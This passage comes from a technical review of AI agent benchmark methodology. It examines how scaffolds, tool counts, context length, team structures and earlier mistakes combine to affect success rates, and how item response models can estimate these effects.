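The equation predicts that adding tools worsens a single agent's performance relative to a team's, because the single agent is the most efficient structure. The interactions of tool count with overhead and error amplification also differ between structures, but they are too small to reverse this prediction. Kim and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that many tools put teams at a disadvantage, yet they recommend a decentralized team for a task with 16 tools. With only six different tool counts, though, the evidence for an interaction in either direction is weak (grouped p = 0.205).

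Kim and colleagues consider their most robust finding to be that extra agents help less once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The term that represents this most directly, the single agent's success multiplied by the number of agents, has a grouped p-value of 0.105. The main effect of the single agent's success remains significant after grouping, but it shows only that teams tend to do well on tasks that one agent does well. The last row of the table gives their finding some support.

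The equation's predictors also overlap a good deal. Besides the number of agents, they include five measures of coordination, which Kim and colleagues describe as constants for each structure. Five structures allow only four independent comparisons, so the data cannot determine separate effects for six predictors that depend on structure alone. One of the coordination measures, "error amplification", comes from an analysis of the agents' transcripts and is 17.2 for independent agents. Although it looks like a multiplier, it is far larger than the ratio of failure rates on tasks, which was only 1.2 (63% for independent agents against 53% for a single agent).

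In cross-validation, the full equation explained 37.3% of the variance in success rates, while an equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%. The Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra terms and is better when lower, was −243.2 without the interactions and −236.3 with them.

The equation did better at choosing a structure, picking the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, but it had been fitted partly to other configurations from the same benchmarks. For three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the hybrid would be best, with a success rate of 56%. The hybrid achieved 39% to 44%, and a centralized or decentralized team beat it with each model.

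### Whether one scaffold suits every model

Kapoor and colleagues first ran nine models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's nine benchmarks, for 21,730 attempts in all. On Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, so a single multiplier for switching between these scaffolds would be wrong for one group or the other.

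Hardy, Azam and colleagues (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026) measured how common such reversals are, using a later version of the leaderboard with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They fitted the results on the log-odds scale, with separate terms for models, scaffolds, tasks and each pair of these. From the fit they calculated how closely the rankings of models under two scaffolds agree, where 1 is perfect agreement. The result was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and 0.151 on Online Mind2Web.

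With many tasks, this measure is roughly

variance between models ÷ (variance between models + variance of model–scaffold combinations).

A value of 0.151 therefore means that effects specific to particular combinations vary more than five times as much as the lasting differences between models. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577, because only two scaffolds were available on that benchmark. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the benchmark's model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

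*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with each of three scaffolds at two levels of difficulty, using questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting, the second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third writes a complete plan before carrying it out. At the easier level, the third scaffold gave GPT-5.5 its best result, 84.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 its worst, 22.6%, which was 23 points below Haiku's best.

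The effect of the scaffold also depended on the task. With attempts spoiled by a software fault excluded, Claude Opus 4.7's results at the easier level differed by no more than 3 points across scaffolds. At the harder level they ranged from 56% with ReAct to 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The better scaffold multiplied the odds of success by about 4 at the harder level and by about 1.2 or 1.3 at the easier one, so a ceiling on accuracy does not explain the difference. A test on the log-odds scale clearly rejected equal scaffold effects for all five models.

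Starace had expected stronger models to be less sensitive to the scaffold, but Opus had the largest gap. Results on SWE-bench Verified seem to support the original expectation. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the much stronger Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The odds ratio between the highest and lowest scores is also smaller for Opus, at 1.3 compared with 2.3 for Sonnet. However, the Sonnet range includes several scaffolds that the Opus range does not, including the weakest.

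Some apparent interactions rest on very few tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for three models and four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku 4.5 by one task with three of the scaffolds and by three tasks with the "few-shot" scaffold, which includes worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues had excluded a few-shot scaffold for the same benchmark because its examples came from the test itself. If the few-shot scaffold in the 2026 paper has the same fault, the larger gap may partly reflect how well each model uses leaked answers.

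The effects of scaffold components can also simply add up. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components, using a small model on questions that require combining facts. An additive equation explained 87% of the variance in held-out scores, compared with 75% for one that also included every pairwise interaction. The second equation had 16 parameters for 32 averages, so it probably fitted noise. A larger experiment might still find interactions.

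### Scaffolds that change several conditions at once

"Scaffold" is as broad a factor as "environment" in Galyean's three-factor list. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examines the source code of coding agents and finds that they provide from 0 to 35 tools. They also differ in how much earlier work they keep in context and in whether the user, the program or the model decides what happens next. An analyst who applies one multiplier for the scaffold and another for its number of tools could count the tools twice.

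Starace's comparison has this problem because the ReAct scaffold had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. Opus's 28-point gain therefore combines the effects of different tools and a different way of working. Only the comparison between the other two scaffolds, which had identical tools, isolates the effect of the way of working.

A scaffold can also affect performance by making runs longer. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compares two agent interfaces with the same capabilities, typed commands and the Model Context Protocol (a standard way of connecting models to tools). On simulated household tasks, Qwen3-14B averaged 46.9 model calls with typed commands and 57.1 with the protocol, while tokens per call stayed at about 4,500. If longer runs cause more failures, multiplying the interface's total effect by a separate factor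 for long runs would count the effect of the added length twice.

### When more tools help

A tool's benefit depends first on the task. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that tools raised accuracy on questions a program could answer, but also made comparisons between models more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The effect of wording therefore depended on whether the models had tools.

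Training can reverse the effect of adding tools. In *TimeART* (2026), going from 5 to 21 tools for analysing time series lowered the accuracy of an untrained Qwen3 8B from 43.5% to 40.3%, but raised the accuracy of a model trained to use those tools from 48.5% to 57.1%. Because the effect changes direction, rescaling the accuracy scores would not remove this interaction. Similarly, in *InData* (2025), large models did better with all 100 data-analysis tools than with only the ones each question needed, while small models did better with fewer.

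How a model receives its tools also matters. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares supplying only the relevant tool descriptions with supplying 128, most of them irrelevant. With all 128, average accuracy fell by 2.3 points when models requested tools in a structured data format, rose by 5.5 points when they wrote code to call them, and fell by 32 points when they had to find the tools in a file system. Each condition had only 31 test items, so the first two changes could be due to chance, but the 32-point drop is too large to dismiss.

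None of these experiments tests an agent with the same useful tool at several context lengths, so it is still unclear whether a tool helps less in a long context.

### Many tools or a long context

Every tool needs a description, so adding tools normally lengthens the prompt. *AgentFlux* (2025) reports that raising the number of tools from 12 to 30 lowered a small model's tool-use score from 16% to 10.4%. The paper attributes the drop to context length, since the descriptions had grown to 9,800 tokens. But the model also had more tools to choose from, and the experiment changed both together.

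Adding irrelevant text without adding tools can separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of a harder choice between tools. In an invented example, an agent with 10 tools fails on 20% of tasks. With the same tools and enough padding to match the length of 100 tool descriptions, it fails on 25%. With 100 actual tools, it fails on 30%. The multiplier is then 1.25 for length, 1.2 for the harder choice, and 1.5 for both together. An analyst who rates the last case as both "many tools" (1.5) and "long context" (1.25) predicts a failure rate of 37.5% instead of 30%.

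None of the tool experiments above includes such padding. The closest test, in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), uses answer options instead of tools. It kept the question and options the same and added irrelevant text until the prompt was about as long as one with 100 options, or longer. Some models stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the number of options caused most of their difficulty. Others did much worse with padding, particularly when it was English text and there were already 100 options. The effects of length and number seem to interact in some models but not others.

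The type of padding would matter for tools too. *AgentLongBench* (2026) finds that models have more trouble with questions about tool output than with questions about the environment's replies, even in contexts of equal length. If the padding were easier to ignore than a tool description, the effect of length would look too small and the effect of choosing among tools too large.

Similarity between tools also varies with the number of tools and the length of the prompt. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier findings that accuracy falls as similar tools are added, but adding them also increases the number of tools. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) instead varies the share of alternative tools that are look-alikes, from none to all. Accuracy stayed flat for all five models, with 350 tasks in each condition. However, prompt length can still vary when the number of tools is fixed.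 In *SLCA-GRPO* (2026), sets of similar tools had shorter descriptions than random sets of the same size, so a shorter prompt could hide some of the harm from similarity.

### Mistakes that stay in the context

An agent's earlier steps become part of the context for its later ones, so the later steps can depend on the earlier ones, as with an operator's successive actions. A long run also has a long context, so an analyst could easily confuse the effect of earlier mistakes with the effect of context length.

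Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the two with a simple task. The model was given a list of words with a number for each, then received one word per turn and had to keep a running total of the numbers. If a model got each turn right 99% of the time, independently of the others, half of its runs would be free of mistakes after about 69 turns. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were free of mistakes by turn 15. Its accuracy on individual turns fell along the way.

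The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The histories had the same number of turns and the same format, so any difference between them came from the mistakes. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start because of the length, though it barely dropped for the largest models. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, and larger models were no less affected. Earlier mistakes did not affect Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering.

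Data on human operators rarely separate the harm a first failure does from what it reveals about the crew. Sinha and colleagues inserted the mistakes themselves, so the mistakes caused the entire drop in accuracy.

In ordinary runs, long contexts contain more mistakes than short ones, so a length multiplier estimated from those runs already includes some of the effect of mistakes. An analyst who wants a separate factor for earlier mistakes should estimate the length multiplier from runs with no earlier mistakes.

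Earlier mistakes can also influence which mistake comes next. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that more than 75% of seven models' wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions repeated a wrong answer already in the context. With three wrong options, a wrong answer chosen at random would be a repeat about a third of the time if the context contained one of them, and more often if it contained several.

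A failed tool call adds an error message to the context, uses up a step, and may leave a file or web page in a different state. Kapoor and colleagues found that on two of their benchmarks, agents almost never finished a run without a failed call. Runs in which the agent corrected a mistake were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, but mistakes may be easier to correct on easier tasks, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

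*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) compares inserted text with a control, an irrelevant block at least as long. The inserted blocks did far more harm to a counter the model had to carry from step to step than to the work within each step. Researchers could apply the same control to failed calls by separately replacing the error message with neutral text of equal length, restoring the files or web page to their earlier state, and giving back the lost step. None of these studies does this, and until one does, separate multipliers for failed calls, long contexts and long runs will partly measure the same thing.

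## Item response models: adding difficulty in place of multiplying error rates

Item response theory is a branch of statistics developed for exams. It separates the ability of test takers from the difficulty of the questions. Researchers now apply it to AI models, treating the models as test takers and benchmark tasks as questions. It can also combine the effects of conditions such as a long context or a missing tool, with each condition adding to a task's difficulty instead of multiplying its error rate.

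### The Rasch model

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test taker one ability and each question one difficulty. If *P* is the probability of success, then

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = ability − difficulty.

The left-hand side is the log odds of success, measured in logits. A test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.72.

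| | Question with difficulty 0 | Question with difficulty 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ability 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Ability 3 | 95% | 50% |

The stronger test taker's lead is 7 percentage points on the easy question and 23 on the hard one, but it is the same on both when measured in logits.

Two extensions bring in conditions. The linear logistic test model builds a question's difficulty by adding up contributions from its features, such as the number of steps in a calculation. The many-facet Rasch model adds terms for other parts of the test, such as the strictness of the examiner who marks an essay. For an AI model, the log odds of success could then be

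ability − task difficulty − effect of long context − effect of missing tool.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, so a condition that adds 2.3 logits of difficulty multiplies the odds of error by 10. Item response models therefore still use multipliers, but they apply them to the odds of error instead of the error rate. SPAR-H's adjustment formula does the same, and the SPAR-H manual discusses the Rasch model in its treatment of complexity.

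### Three predictions from the same data

Suppose that errors occur on 1% of attempts under ordinary conditions and on 10% under either of two harmful conditions. The three rules give very different predictions for both conditions together:

| Rule | Calculation | Error rate with both |
|---|---|---:|
| Multiply probabilities | 0.01 × 10 × 10 | 100% |
| Add the increases | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 | 19% |
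| Add log odds | odds of (1/99) × 11 × 11 = 1.22 | 55% |

The log odds of success are 4.60 at baseline and 2.20 under either condition alone, so each condition adds 2.40 logits of difficulty. Together, the two conditions lower the log odds to −0.20, a 55% chance of error.

Results for each condition alone fit all three rules equally well, so only a test with both conditions present can distinguish them. In this example, thirty attempts would usually be enough, because the rules predict 30, about 6, and 16 or 17 errors.

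When errors are rare, adding log odds gives nearly the same result as multiplying probabilities, just as SPAR-H's two formulas nearly agree. If the error rate is 0.01% at baseline and 0.1% under either of two conditions alone, both methods predict a rate of about 1% under the two conditions together, while adding the increases predicts 0.19%. If the effects on rare errors actually add, an item response model overestimates the combined rate by a factor of about five.

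Like SPAR-H's formula, the logit scale doesn't prevent double counting. If the two conditions are one circumstance under two names, the correct error rate is 10%, not 55%.

### Why each task needs its own difficulty

Item response models have an advantage when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose a condition multiplies the odds of error by 11 on every task. Half the tasks normally have an error rate of 1% and the other half 90%, so the condition raises these rates to 10% and 99%. The average rate rises from 45.5% to 54.5%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.4. A researcher who worked from the averages would predict an error rate of 1.4% for the easy tasks, when the true rate is 10%.

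A model with a separate difficulty for each task would recover the factor of 11. This matters for AI benchmarks, which often mix tasks that nearly every model solves with tasks that almost none solve.

### Scales that only rank models and tasks

The best-known use of this approach for AI has no terms for conditions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale from the research group Epoch AI. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the equation

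log odds of score = slope × (capability − difficulty).

The slope accounts for how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index uses different units. *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on it as 130 points and GPT-5's as 150.

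The equation explained an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. But many of the scores came from outside sources that ran different models with different scaffolds. The equation has no term for the scaffold, so a good scaffold's contribution ends up in either the model's estimated capability or the unexplained error.

*FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts the index to rank agents on computer science research tasks. Ten points correspond to one logit, and a task's difficulty is the capability at which an agent passes it half the time. The adapted index too ranks agents and tasks without estimating the effect of any condition.

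A difficulty scale can also shorten a benchmark. In adaptive testing, a program estimates an agent's ability after each task, then chooses a task of about that difficulty, because a task provides the most information when the agent has an even chance of solving it and little when success is almost certain. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, replayed such tests on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With 25 adaptively chosen tasks, the estimated success rate differed from the full result by 3.2 percentage points on average. The error was 4.8 points with 25 random tasks scored by the same item response model, and 7.0 points when the estimate was the share of the random tasks that the agent solved.

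These savings depend on the task difficulties staying the same. If long contexts make some tasks much harder and leave others unchanged, a short test of an agent with a long context could give a misleading result, because the test uses difficulties estimated from runs with shorter contexts.

### Models with separate terms for conditions

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present the UK AI Security Institute's framework for analysing evaluations with hierarchical Bayesian models. These models use partial pooling, which draws estimates based on few results towards the average for similar groups. In one example, the researchers modelled 11,650 attempts by four language models at 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark:

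log odds of success = model + difficulty level + effort effect × reasoning effort + task.

The effort effect can differ for each language model and difficulty level, so the equation allows reasoning to help more on hard tasks than on easy ones. However, only o1 and o3-mini ran at several levels of effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 ran without reasoning, so any estimate of how effort would affect them comes from the statistical model's prior assumptions.

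Some studies model the effects of conditions without giving each question a difficulty. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) uses a logistic model of 21,600 product choices by 3,600 agents, with terms for the experimental condition, reasoning, and their interaction. In several combinations, agents chose the target product at or near 100% of the time. The log odds of 100% is infinite, so the researchers used a Bayesian prior that favours moderate effects. A logit scale keeps predictions below 100%, but when every attempt has the same outcome, the data put no upper limit on the effect, so its estimated size depends on the prior.

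*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent's ability into one term for its language model and another for its scaffold. It also predicts each task's difficulty from the task's features with a linear equation, much as in the linear logistic test model. One set of features was 15 ratings by a language model, such as how much specialist knowledge the task required.

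To test the predictions, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. For new tasks on SWE-bench Verified, this was 0.84 with the rated features, 0.72 with only each agent's average success rate, and 0.945 with difficulties fitted to the actual results. For an entirely new benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the corresponding figures were 0.70, 0.57 and 0.91. (The comparison figure of 0.57 used the language model's average success rate, ignoring the scaffold.)

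The features therefore miss much of what makes a task hard. Bulut similarly found that the software project a task came from explained only 7% of the variation in difficulty. An analyst who estimates difficulty only from a list of conditions should expect large errors for individual tasks, even if the conditions combine exactly as the equation assumes. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Predictions for new tasks are about the wider population, and their uncertainty has to include the variation between tasks.

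### Measuring the departure from a sum

Ge and colleagues concluded that model and scaffold abilities can be added without interaction terms, but warned that this might change as developers train models alongside specialized scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, their measure was 0.930 for combinations of model and scaffold that were not in the fitted data, close to the 0.949 of a statistical model fitted to all the results.

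This is good evidence that the sum ranks successes above failures, but little evidence that the probabilities are right. Halving every predicted probability would leave the order, and hence the measure, unchanged, so the measure couldn't show whether a combination of conditions fails 19% or 55% of the time.

Bulut tested additivity more directly by including a term for each pairing of model and scaffold, as Hardy and colleagues also did:

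log odds of success = model + scaffold + pair − task difficulty.

The pair term measures how far a combination departs from the sum. In 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, its standard deviation was 0.54 logits, compared with 1.29 for models. A departure of 0.54 logits would raise a success rate from 50% to 63%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 62,682 attempts in 143 runs, the pair term's standard deviation was about 0.3. Leaving it out made the fit clearly worse on both benchmarks, so the effects don't strictly add on the logit scale. The departures were mostly modest, however.

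Some were large enough to matter to a developer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved its best result, solving 53% of tasks, with an agent from the software company EPAM. GPT-4o solved only 26% with the same agent, but 38% to 39% with two other scaffolds.

The pair term includes interaction, chance variation between runs, and differences in scaffold version or number of attempts that the labels don't record. Faulty data can also inflate it. Bulut removed two runs whose task files contradicted their reported scores, including one with a reported score of 69.6% whose file marked every task unsolved. Leaving them in would have made the variance of the pair term more than five times as large.

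### Predicting untested combinations

Bulut also predicted the success rates of runs left out of the fit. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for the item response model and two simpler methods. One predicts the average of the same AI model's other runs. The other adds the AI model's average to the scaffold's average, then subtracts the overall average.

| Runs to predict | Number | Same model's average | Adding average rates | Item response model |
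|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified, model and scaffold seen only apart | 36 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 7.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, only one of them seen | 83 | 15.7 | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, model and scaffold both seen | 102 | 4.9 | 12.1 | 4.1 |

The item response model did much better than adding average rates when both the model and the scaffold had appeared before. But this doesn't show that effects combine better on the logit scale, because the two methods also estimate the effects differently. For example, if the overall average is 50%, a scaffold with no effect of its own might average 70% because strong models use it. For a model that also averages 70%, adding average rates would then predict 70 + 70 − 50 = 90%, when the right answer is 70%. This counts the models' strength twice, like the crude multipliers for short time and stress in the opening section. The item response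 model can avoid this because it estimates both effects together. A fair test of the scales would compare it with an additive model of probabilities fitted in the same way.

The same model's average is a better baseline for judging whether the scaffold term helps. For the 36 new combinations on SWE-bench Verified, that average was as accurate as the full item response model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the full item response model's error was less than a point lower than the average's.

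Larger interactions would make such predictions much worse. In Bulut's simulated leaderboards, the average error for untested combinations was about 5 points when the pair term had a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, and 14 to 15 points when it was 1.0.

### Questions that are harder for some models

Using a single ability score means assuming that a model's strength carries over equally from one question to another. Differential item functioning occurs when two test takers have the same ability but different chances of success on a question. This interaction between test taker and question appears on the logit scale as a departure from ability minus difficulty.

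Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests the interpretation of images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the developers optimized for different skills. Differences in scaffolds could also contribute to such gaps.

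Conditions can interact with questions in the same way. In earlier experiments, long contexts hurt performance more when the evidence was scattered through the text. A single difficulty term for length would be too small for questions with scattered evidence and too large for others. Researchers can add an interaction term, but they need enough questions of each kind to estimate it.

The Rasch model also assumes that an extra unit of ability helps equally on every task. Bulut found that a model with a separate slope for each task fitted SWE-bench Verified better. The two models' ability estimates correlated at .995, so the choice of model hardly affects a ranking by ability. The choice matters more when estimating the size of a condition's effect. A condition that lowers ability by one unit multiplies the odds of failure by 2.7 on a task with a slope of 1, and by 7.4 on a task with a slope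 of 2.

### Outcomes that are not independent

Item response models normally assume that attempts are independent once ability and difficulty are known. Agents' results often violate this assumption. Luettgau and colleagues found that on most GAIA tasks, models either passed every attempt or failed every one. A model with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt would pass all ten or fail all ten only 0.2% of the time.

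The difference matters for anyone who relies on retries. A model that fails independently on half its attempts fails twice in a row 25% of the time, but one that always fails on half the tasks and never on the others does so 50% of the time, because a second attempt doesn't help. To allow for such differences between tasks, Luettgau and colleagues used a beta-binomial model, in which success rates vary around the value the equation predicts.

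Several outcomes from one run can also depend on each other. *FrontierCS 2* records how far a run's final score was from a human reference and which of the task's metrics beat that reference. One mistake could worsen all of these results, so the statistical model includes a shared effect for each run. Without it, several consequences of one mistake would count as separate evidence about the agent. An operator's successive actions can depend on each other in a similar way, and rating the difficulty of each action separately cannot capture that dependence.

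Repeated runs of the same model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified also varied more than Bulut's model predicted. Its nominal 95% intervals for these runs contained the ability estimated from the full benchmark only 58% of the time.

### Conditions that never vary apart

An equation can't separate the effects of two conditions that always occur together. If one model appears only with one scaffold, and that scaffold appears with no other model, the results determine only the sum of their abilities, so a strong model with a weak scaffold fits as well as a weak model with a strong scaffold.

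Public leaderboards have many such cases. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models in Bulut's data appeared with only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appeared with only one model. Using all the runs, Bulut attributed 53% of the variation in ability to models, 38% to scaffolds and 9% to pairs. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to compare them properly, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%, but the interval for the scaffold share still ran from 2% to 39%.

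The remedy is to run the missing combinations of models and scaffolds. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes Corral, a framework that varies models and scaffolds independently on a fixed set of tasks. A common reference scaffold also helps. Bulut estimated the abilities of 25 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 without using runs in the reference scaffold, and these estimates correlated at .95 with the models' abilities in that scaffold.

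The same problem arises with the number of tools and context length when there are no padded prompts to separate their effects. If together they add one logit of difficulty, a split of 0.9 for length and 0.1 for the number of tools fits the data as well as 0.5 for each.
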